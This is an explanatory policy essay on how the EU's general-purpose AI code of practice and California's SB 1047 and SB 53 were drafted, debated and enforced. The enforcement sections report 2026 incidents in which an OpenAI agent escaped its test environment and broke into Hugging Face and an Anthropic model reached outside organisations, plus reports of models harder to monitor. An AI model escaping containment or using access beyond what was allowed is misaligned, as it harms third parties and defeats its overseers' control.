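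The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, invited participants in July 2024. Nearly 1,000 joined the opening meeting online on 30 September. They came from model developers, firms that build on their models, industry associations, civil society groups, universities and organisations of rights holders. The AI Office also chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had expressed interest, and they wrote the drafts. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the office's job as coordinating the discussions and documenting the results.

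One working group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means and how a company should organise itself to manage it. The final safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), lists the names of the nine people who led those three groups. Yoshua Bengio, who also led the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired the group on technical measures. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance.

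The chairs published their first draft on 14 November 2024 and gave participants two weeks to comment in writing. They received 354 submissions and had three weeks to deal with them before the second draft came out on 19 December. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), participants could also comment orally in working group meetings, put questions to the chairs and answer the chairs' questions through online polls. The chairs also met model providers in separate workshops and briefed the AI Board and a working group of the European Parliament.

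The third draft was due in mid-February 2025 but was published on 11 March. It had two commitments for all providers and 16 more for providers of systemic-risk models (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). The chairs removed the second draft's examples of performance indicators, which would have helped outsiders judge whether a company was keeping a commitment. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they told participants not to expect any in the final version. They tightened the commitments on reporting instead.

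The final code appeared on 10 July, more than two months after the statutory deadline and about three weeks before companies' duties began.

### What the safety chapter requires

The safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. In their closing statement, which accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs say they wrote it assuming it would apply to between five and fifteen companies.

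Each signatory adopts a safety framework, much like the ones that companies had promised in Seoul. The company defines tiers of risk, says which safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when its models will reach the next one. Before it releases a model, it has to:

1. identify the systemic risks that the model could create;
2. analyse each risk, partly by testing the model;
3. decide whether the risks are acceptable under its own criteria;
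4. if they are not, add safeguards and go through the assessment again.

Companies still set their own thresholds, as they did under the Seoul commitments. The main difference is that signatories send their framework and a report on each model to a regulator, the AI Office, so officials can compare what a company planned with what it did. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute, observed that the third draft drew largely on companies' existing practices and on voluntary international promises. That made the code easier to sign, but the weaknesses of those practices could carry over into it.

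The chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The length of this list was one of the main disputes during drafting. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the draft's selected risks left out discrimination and loss of privacy. The AI Act itself counts harm to fundamental rights as a possible systemic risk.

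The chairs kept the short list of four named risks but partly met the critics' demands by requiring signatories to look for other systemic risks too. The chapter directs them to consider public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, with discrimination and privacy as examples. A company must always assess the four named risks, but it can decide that a model's effect on privacy is too small or too ordinary to count as systemic.

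### External evaluation from the first draft to the final text

Whether outsiders must test a model before its release was another point of conflict. The chairs' answer changed with each draft.

The first draft committed signatories to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and suitable outside evaluators. The Decoder pointed out that this went further than the Act, whose explanatory preamble mentions testing that may be internal or external "as appropriate" (Recital 114). The site also asked whether anyone, including the AI Office, had the expertise to test the most complex models.

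The second draft left companies more room to exempt themselves, but industry commenters still objected to the access that evaluators would get. They said the expected engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access went far beyond normal practice. They suggested relying more on scrutiny after release, such as independent research and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws).

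Reactions to the third draft's provisions on external assessment differed sharply. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the code as a whole had become much weaker since the first draft, but welcomed changes that made it harder for a provider to excuse itself from external assessment. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2025) thought the draft had weakened external assessment, citing exemptions for companies with enough expertise of their own and for models "similarly safe" to ones already assessed. The trade association techUK (2025) told its members that companies would need outside experts. Industry commenters in this round asked the chairs to encourage external assessment rather than require it, because the Act allowed internal or external assessment, the science was young and qualified assessors were few.

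The final text requires external evaluation with two exceptions, neither of which is for a company's own expertise. The first is for a model that is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The company must see no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and the new model must not score noticeably higher on tests of general and dangerous capabilities. A genuinely new frontier model should not qualify, although the company makes the comparison itself. One weakness is that a model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference without having undergone the code's full assessment, if the company knows it well and has no reason to think it unsafe.

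The second exception is for a company that cannot find qualified evaluators. The company must start looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and must treat the lack of outside testing as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

The final text also gives evaluators most of what industry had resisted. They should get enough computing power and enough time, which the chapter suggests should be at least 20 working days in most cases. Where appropriate, they should see the model's internal activity and its written reasoning, and test the version with the fewest safeguards. A company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions and results without their permission. This matters because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass.

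The reasons for these changes are only partly public. The chairs' closing statement mentions "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but doesn't link them to particular measures. The exception for companies that cannot find an evaluator seems to respond to the argument that there were too few evaluators. Recital 114 probably explains why the chairs allowed exceptions at all, since a code that only spells out the Act's duties cannot demand much more than the Act does. Comments from civil society may have helped to remove the exemption for in-house expertise, but the drafts alone cannot prove it.

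### Complaints that companies had too much influence, or too little

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track corporate lobbying, published an investigation of how the code was drafted. They used interviews and lobbying papers to argue that large technology companies had structural advantages. Model providers could discuss the text with the chairs in their own workshops. Most other participants had to make their case in very large online meetings, where they typed questions into an app and voted on which ones the chairs should answer.

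The Commission's timetable supports the point about access. Providers had their first workshop on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. The Commission announced additional workshops, for civil society and for firms that build on other companies' models, only with the third draft in March 2025, when one round of drafting remained. It justified the providers' workshops by calling these companies the code's "main addressees", and it promised to share the minutes with all participants. The justification is partly reasonable, because the chairs needed to know whether developers could carry out the measures. But people whom a model might harm also have a strong interest in the text, and reading the minutes afterwards is a poor substitute for taking part.

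It is harder to show that access changed the result. The chairs dropped the performance indicators and kept the list of mandatory risks short, which suited the companies, but they went against industry's requests on external evaluation. Some of what companies asked for in their lobbying papers matches the final code, but the chairs could have reached the same conclusions for their own reasons, such as the limits of the Act.

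The two groups also complained to the European Ombudsman, who examines maladministration in EU institutions, about possible conflicts of interest at consultancies the Commission had hired to help run the process. This issue is separate from the workshops, because the consultants supported the drafting while the chairs decided what went into the text.

Companies had the opposite complaint, saying that drafts went beyond the Act, were repetitive and gave too little weight to trade secrets. They also objected to promising to follow AI Office guidance that did not exist yet. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code in its existing form. In early July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. The Commission refused and published the code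 a week later.

The chairs defended the result as the best framework of its kind in the world, but they agreed with part of industry's case. The Act's computing threshold for systemic risk covered a handful of models when lawmakers chose it, and the chairs cited estimates that it would cover hundreds within a few years. They had written the chapter for the field's leaders, so they asked the Commission to raise the threshold, consider capabilities as well as computing power, and give companies a quick way to contest the classification.

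They had complaints of their own about the Commission. They asked it to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and to model its hiring more closely on the UK AI Security Institute, which pays technical staff well above normal government rates and recruits them in person in California. They also found that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to follow frontier developments, because the staff were always working to urgent deadlines.

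### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. The Commission's more recent list has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, ServiceNow and smaller European developers such as Aleph Alpha. Most of the smaller signatories do not train frontier models, so the safety chapter makes little difference to them.

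Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to meet its transparency and copyright duties by other means. The company said that it supported AI safety (The Standard, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*), but it criticised the rest of the code for "overreach", according to TechInformed. No Chinese company was on the list of signatories when TechInformed examined it, although Zhipu AI had signed the Seoul commitments the year before.

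xAI accepted the safety chapter, the longest and most demanding of the three, and turned down the two short ones, which suggests that the safety rules were not companies' main objection. By refusing to sign, Meta avoided specific promises that the AI Office could check, but it then had to show that its own methods were just as good.

Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code consistently. Meta did not sign the code, so it does not take part in these discussions.

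### The scientific panel and its alerts

The Act also created a permanent scientific panel to advise the people who enforce it. Under Article 68, the Commission selects members for their up-to-date expertise in AI and their independence from AI developers, and must aim for a fair balance of gender and geography. The Commission's rules allow up to 60 members, who do not represent their employers or governments.

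The panel can advise on tests and on which models count as posing systemic risk. Its strongest tool is the "qualified alert" in Article 90. The panel may send one to the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons. The Commission may then demand information or evaluate the model, but does not have to.

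The panel can use an alert to raise a problem that officials have overlooked or would rather avoid, whereas most expert advisers answer the questions officials ask them. The Commission would have to explain itself if it ignored a well-argued warning that later proved right. But the panel depends on what its members can find out, and companies keep much of the information about their models private.

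The Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026, ten months after the duties on general-purpose models began. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge, chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. At a special meeting on 9 October, members discussed the summer's security incidents with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They then contributed questions to the AI Office's inquiries at OpenAI and Anthropic.

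The panel first met in person on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that members discussed their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. Members could also propose their own topics. The report mentions no qualified alert. The panel's known contribution so far is the set of questions, which went to the companies within months of the incidents, quickly for a body that had just started work.

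Civil society also has a formal place in a separate advisory forum. On 16 November, the forum's members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera as one of their two co-chairs. She is from the European branch of CDT, the organisation that had criticised the code's list of risks.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Companies had a year to adapt before the Commission could enforce the rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale in the EU. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

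The AI Office first used these powers after two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Virkkunen said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

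In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether any had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. Uuk adds that it also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor.

The AI Office has been working out what parts of the code mean in practice. In July 2026 it discussed with experts from 19 organisations how to score external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, says that an evaluator should be free of the developer's influence over its management, money and operations. The independence requirement matters because a company that pays its evaluator and can choose a different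 one next time has some influence over the result, even if the evaluator is fully qualified.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers the commitment that makes specific people in a company responsible for risk. It distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who own them, and independently checking that the system works. It also includes a detailed checklist for companies.

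Critics think enforcement relies too much on companies' own reports. In an open letter to EU leaders, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy, called for the Commission to use all its powers, including fines and removing models from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check companies' claims about computing power and test results. The letter identifies a real weakness, because external evaluators examine models for the companies, and the AI Office can judge a report properly only if it has staff who could have done the tests themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) had already described criticism within the EU of the pace and resources of enforcement.

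On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

A formal case would face a legal obstacle because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

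The code partly supports the Commission's argument. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the safety chapter, which calls on companies to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and names loss of control as a risk they must always consider. But the code describes ways to meet the Act's duties and cannot extend them to activities the Act leaves out. The Commission would have a stronger case if one of the models involved was already on sale, or if the tests exposed weaknesses that also affected models on sale. If the exemption covers the incidents, the EU can require a company to plan for a model escaping human control but may be unable to fine it when a model escapes from a test before release.

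## California: from a vetoed bill to a transparency law

California is home to most of the leading American AI companies, so its legislature can set rules for frontier AI even when Congress does not. In 2024 it passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of academics for advice. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires developers to disclose how they handle such risks. Legislative staff published detailed analyses of SB 53 as it changed, so readers can see where legislators adopted the academics' advice and where they dropped it.

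### SB 1047 and the scientists on both sides

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of doing so.

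Developers would also have had to hire independent auditors, and a new state board would have set the auditing standards. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of its training compute, or 30% for a repeat offence, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

AI scientists argued about the bill in public. In August 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, together with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, wrote to California's leaders that the bill was the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They complained that sandwich shops faced more rules than AI systems that could cause a catastrophe.

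Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose ImageNet dataset helped start the modern AI boom, argued in *Fortune* the same week that the bill would hurt universities, small companies and open models. She objected to punishing developers for how others used their models, and thought the shutdown requirement would discourage developers from sharing them. Bengio replied that the requirement covered only copies under the developer's control. Andrew Ng, another Stanford computer scientist, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also opposed the bill. Ng wanted governments to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the general technology.

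Part of this disagreement was about facts, such as how soon a model might help someone cause a disaster. The rest was about who should pay to prevent misuse, and more research could not settle that. Some of the scientists also had a financial interest. LeCun's employer opposed the bill, and Li had co-founded World Labs, an AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill. Pho (2026) recalls in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, an unusual step over a state bill.

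### Newsom's veto and the working group

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, and the bill did not take into account whether a model was being used for high-risk purposes. He wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The phrase has no settled meaning, but it seems to mean measuring how fast AI is improving and basing the rules on the trend.

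Newsom asked Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to prepare a report. Chayes heads Berkeley's computing college, and Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court, was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace at the time. Li had been a prominent opponent of the vetoed bill. Bengio and Lessig, who had supported it, were among the reviewers of the draft.

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie were the lead writers, with 13 colleagues and five senior advisers from the same institutions and Berkeley. None of them listed a company affiliation, but Li was running World Labs, and Cuéllar sat on the board of Inflection AI, one of the companies that had made pledges to the White House in 2023.

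The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 with an online form for comments. The group received more than 60 responses, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), followed on 17 June. It summarises the criticisms but does not name who made them, so outsiders cannot tell whose arguments prevailed.

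After the comments, the writers strengthened their criticism of thresholds based only on training compute, discussed protecting whistleblowers who are not employees, and put more emphasis on starting incident reporting with a narrow definition. They also added new evidence of risk, such as a test on which OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists.

The report falls slightly short of the trajectory analysis that Newsom had asked for. It collects recent test results and relies on the *International AI Safety Report* for broader context. It reports that experts disagree about whether future progress will be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, and it makes no forecast of its own.

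### Lessons from tobacco, energy and the internet

Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence includes more than harm that has already happened. Nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. They also look for guidance in the history of other technologies, mainly in three cases.

Tobacco companies knew from their own research that smoking was harmful but emphasised doubt in public. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only one cautious line of warning on each packet, and weak federal regulation overrode stronger efforts by the states. The report concludes that companies should have to disclose what they know about their products' risks.

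ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. Independent assessment might have given governments the same information much earlier. This case is the report's main historical argument for outside checks on companies' claims.

The internet's designers built it for a small community of people who trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It spread out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. The weaknesses it exposed remained as the internet became commercial, because by then they were hard to remove. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy uses this history to argue for building safety into AI early.

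Some commenters replied that AI companies, unlike tobacco companies, already publish safety frameworks and test results. The report accepts that the motives may differ. A more serious problem is the choice of cases, because the early warnings proved right in all three. The 1970s fears about recombinant DNA, which turned out to be exaggerated, would have made a useful contrast. This bias matters less for the report's recommendations than it would for a ban, since disclosure is a fairly small burden if the feared harm never occurs.

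### What the report recommended and what became law

The report sets out principles under the motto "trust but verify", which means relying on companies' expertise while giving outsiders ways to check their claims. It takes no position on any bill. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

| Recommendation | SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose safety and security practices | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it | Adopted |
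| Disclose testing before release, including how independent the testers were | Large developers summarise their risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved | Weakened |
| Disclose how developers obtain training data and how people use the models | No such duty | Left out |
| Have third parties assess risks | Large developers describe how they use third parties; no audit | Weakened |
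| Protect independent researchers from legal threats | No such protection | Left out |
| Consider broad protection for whistleblowers | Covers employees who work on critical safety risks | Weakened |
| Require developers to report incidents and let users do so | Developers must report; the public may | Adopted, with narrow definitions |
| Avoid relying on compute alone or on generic company size | Compute, plus company revenue for the stricter duties | Partly contradicted |
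| Keep thresholds up to date | A state department advises; the legislature decides | Weakened |

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It covers incidents involving weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control.

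SB 53 gives legal force to the Seoul pledge to publish a framework. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework. But the company still writes the framework, and it may weaken its promises if it publishes the new version and explains the changes within 30 days. The law therefore left Anthropic free in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause unilaterally.

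The two omissions on disclosure concern subjects where companies are especially secretive. The report cites a 2024 index on which major developers averaged 32% for openness about how they obtain data and 15% for openness about their models' effects after release. California already had a law on training data, which may explain the first omission. No comparable law covers how people use the models.

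Independent researchers also got less protection than the report had recommended. Many companies' terms of service forbid the kinds of testing that reveal safety flaws, so a researcher who tries to bypass a model's safeguards risks a ban or a lawsuit. The working group recommended a "safe harbor", or legal protection, for people who test models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Computer security researchers already have similar protections.

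### Whistleblowers

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. The working group pointed out that these laws may not be enough for AI, because releasing a dangerous model against a company's own policy might be legal. It suggested considering protection for good-faith reports of risk, and discussed extending that protection to contractors.

SB 53 protects some reports of danger even if nobody has broken a law. The danger must be specific and substantial and result from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But these rights belong only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill shortly before the final vote, so SB 53 does not protect outside auditors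 and red-teamers.

In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises these late changes for narrowing who is eligible for protection. If an engineer discovers a danger outside her own duties, California's general whistleblower law would probably still protect her for reporting a breach of SB 53. She would have less protection if the danger broke no rule, which was the gap the working group had identified. Business groups argued that existing law was sufficient and that terms such as "substantial danger" were too subjective, especially in research, where experts often disagree about what is risky.

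### How much the report influenced the law

SB 53 began in early 2025 as a smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers. Wiener added the transparency and incident reporting rules in July, three weeks after the final report appeared. In an analysis that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted the report at length to justify further amendments. One made companies disclose the capability thresholds they use, and another required annual independent audits starting in 2030.

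The bill's formal findings also copied several of the report's principles almost word for word. In the report, one principle is that "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" are key instruments of transparency. The bill's version left out third-party evaluations, which the bill did not yet require.

In its July analysis, the committee cited the report's criticism of compute thresholds as a reason to add a $100 million revenue threshold, so that start-ups would not be overburdened. But the report also warns against generic measures of company size, because they can miss small firms with powerful models, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Business groups that wanted changes to SB 53 then quoted this warning to oppose the revenue threshold, and another passage to oppose detailed disclosure.

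By September the committee was listing changes that legislators had made to meet the opposition's concerns:

- They removed the audits.
- They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.
- They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.
- They took away the attorney general's power to update who the law covers. The Department of Technology may now only recommend updates to the legislature.
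- Companies no longer had to publish their assessments of risks from models used internally. They send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

The removal of the audit requirement is the best evidence of lobbying. Commenters on the draft report had said that there were too few qualified auditors and no agreed standards, and legislators had already responded by delaying the requirement until 2030. They removed it anyway, so some of the opposition was probably to the audits themselves. Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) also attributes the weakening of the law to technology industry lobbying.

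Wiener also knew that Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, could veto a second bill, so he left out the features that had caused the most trouble, such as mandatory shutdown and the ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks. *California's SB 53*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, lists several of these omissions. Anthropic supported SB 53 because it preferred disclosure to SB 1047's technical mandates. It also said that the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did.

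The working group probably influenced the design of SB 53 more than its strength. It gave legislators a respectable alternative to SB 1047 and arguments to defend it, but some version of the disclosure rules might have passed without the group. The report's arguments were not enough to secure measures that companies strongly resisted. Newsom's record also suggests that the group had limited influence, since he complained in his veto message that SB 1047 ignored smaller models, then signed a law whose main duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue.

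### How much evidence regulation needs

Newsom's demand for empirical evidence was part of a wider dispute about what governments should know before they regulate AI. Everyone involved accepts that there is an evidence dilemma, but they disagree about what to do while evidence is limited.

Bommasani and colleagues want policy to rest on the best available evidence and to produce more of it. They say disclosure rules, access for independent researchers and incident reports would help governments write better rules later. They also advise policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", the danger AI adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. If a chatbot only repeats instructions that anyone can find online, restricting it may achieve little.

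Like the scaling policies that ARC Evals proposed, this approach can appeal to people who disagree about the danger. It also reduces the chance of imposing expensive rules that target the wrong problem.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments that demand strong evidence before acting can systematically neglect risks that are hard to study or have not yet caused harm, because those risks will look less important than they are. They also note that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. AI companies can benefit from the same demand, because they control much of the evidence they say is missing.

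The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest, and either could support most of SB 53. Both cite tobacco and fossil fuels, and both want governments to make companies reveal more. Casper and colleagues argue that the first objective of regulation should be to find and study risks, and they propose 15 regulatory goals for doing so.

They would probably differ more over a law like SB 1047, which would have restricted releases before anyone had shown that a model could cause a disaster. The answer depends on which mistakes can be undone. Governments can repeal an unnecessary reporting rule fairly easily, but they may be unable to reverse the damage from a model that helps someone start a pandemic. But a ban on releases could keep useful models from the public for years because of a risk that does not exist.

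Some of the working group's members have suggested a compromise in which governments decide in advance how they will respond to particular findings. Under SB 53, the state collects evidence about catastrophic risks, but no finding obliges it to act. Legislators would have to start again with a new bill, and companies could again ask for more evidence.

### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its first serious test came that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Pho reports that the state did not consider the break-in a reportable incident under the law. Wiener said that choosing the narrower law over SB 1047 had been a mistake.

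The late amendments help explain the result. Under the final text, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which for property damage means more than $1 billion. The July 2025 version included loss of control that damaged property, with no minimum amount, so it might have covered the break-in.

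The working group shares some responsibility, because it had advised starting with a narrow definition to avoid too many trivial reports. But it also wanted the agency to review the definition often, and suggested giving it the power to expand the criteria. Legislators followed only the first part of this advice, so the Office of Emergency Services cannot add a new type of incident on its own, even after one as serious as the attack on Hugging Face.

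The rest of the law is harder to judge because the first official summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027, and they will be anonymous. A low number of reported incidents could mean that companies had few accidents or that the law's definitions excluded most of them.

New York and Illinois have followed California in enacting laws on frontier AI that rely on safety frameworks and incident reports, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

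In November 2026 several people who had worked on the California report published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer et al., 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. They call the law a critical first step and say that California must now build up independent evaluation and make sure it hears about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Cuéllar, one of the authors, has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Such moves bring expertise to both sides, but they make it harder to find advisers with no stake in the law.

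On 7 December 2026, the first day of the new session, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had added the audits in 2025, introduced AB 1, which would build on SB 53. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that lawmakers now want independent auditors stationed inside the companies. Another bill, SB 27, would limit the computing power companies may use for AI research and could slow the development of new capabilities. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports both bills but says he would not have endorsed one like SB 27 a year earlier. The incidents of 2026 seem to have changed what legislators are willing to propose more than the working group's arguments for audits did.

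### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override state law, and some members have been trying to do so for AI since before SB 53 passed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 stayed in force.

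Supporters of pre-emption argue that different rules in every state would be expensive to follow, and that small developers would suffer most. Anthropic said when it backed SB 53 that it would prefer a federal law. The argument about differing state rules is weaker for frontier AI than for many other products, because only a few large companies have to comply and the states' laws are similar.

SB 53 already lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal standard in place of California's if the federal standard is at least as strict. The law also bars California's cities and counties from separately regulating catastrophic risks from frontier models.

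A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would set up a federal framework and suspend state laws on AI model development for three years. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that nobody has formally introduced the draft, and that it could conflict with some of California's new proposals. It could also suspend much of SB 53. If the federal framework requires less than California does, the suspension would weaken protection and repeat the pattern that the working group described in the history of tobacco, where a weak national rule displaced stronger state rules.

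## Public comments and other routes into US federal policy

If Congress suspends state laws on AI, more of the rules for frontier AI will have to come from the federal government. Federal agencies usually have to invite public comments before they make a binding rule. The comments are public, so researchers can check what evidence each group gives regulators. In a November 2026 study of comments on AI, businesses cited far fewer sources than universities and civil society groups. But companies can also talk to policymakers in private, where the public can rarely see what evidence they offer.

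### How notice and comment works

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must consider the comments on a proposed rule and respond to the significant ones when it issues the final version. It may reject every suggestion if it gives adequate reasons. Levin (2025) explains that courts long treated a failure to respond as a sign that a rule was arbitrary, until the Supreme Court described responding as a separate procedural duty. People who think an agency has failed to follow this procedure can sue. An agency that wants to repeal a rule must go through the same steps.

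Agencies also publish requests for information, in which they ask questions before proposing anything. These are common in AI policy. In early 2025, for example, the White House asked what its AI Action Plan should contain and received more than 10,000 comments. Agencies are required to respond to comments only on proposed rules, so officials can read these answers without responding.

The Act's exceptions cover military and foreign affairs, grants and contracts, and an agency's internal procedures, among other matters. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes them in detail. An agency may also skip comments for "good cause", which courts have treated as essentially an emergency power. It can then issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and is open to comment only afterwards.

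The Trump administration has used these exceptions often. *Access Denied* (Minovi, 2025) found that 182 of roughly 600 final rules issued by six science agencies in the administration's first six months had bypassed notice and comment. Some of those cases may be routine, such as when an agency deletes a regulation that a court has already struck down and comments would change nothing.

Much of US policy on frontier AI does not go through the public comment procedure, which applies only to agencies' rules. President Biden did not have to invite comments on his 2023 executive order, and the companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 did not have to publish a draft.

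### Who cites what in comments on AI

Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register, the government's journal of rules and notices, for terms such as "frontier model" and "large language model". They selected 40 dockets, the public files on individual proposals or requests, at 10 agencies. Each docket was closely related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance.

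The researchers collected 13,698 comments and removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, because earlier work suggested that short comments rarely contain much substance. Individuals wrote about 80% of the removed comments, and most of the rest were form letters. After they also removed duplicates, unreadable files and appended reports, the researchers had 2,664 comments left.

A language model then extracted the citations. To check the results, the researchers marked up 101 comments by hand. The model found about 90% of the sentences that contained a citation, and about 82% of the sentences it returned were correct. The full set contained about 26,500 citations, more than half of them to websites and a fifth to research articles.

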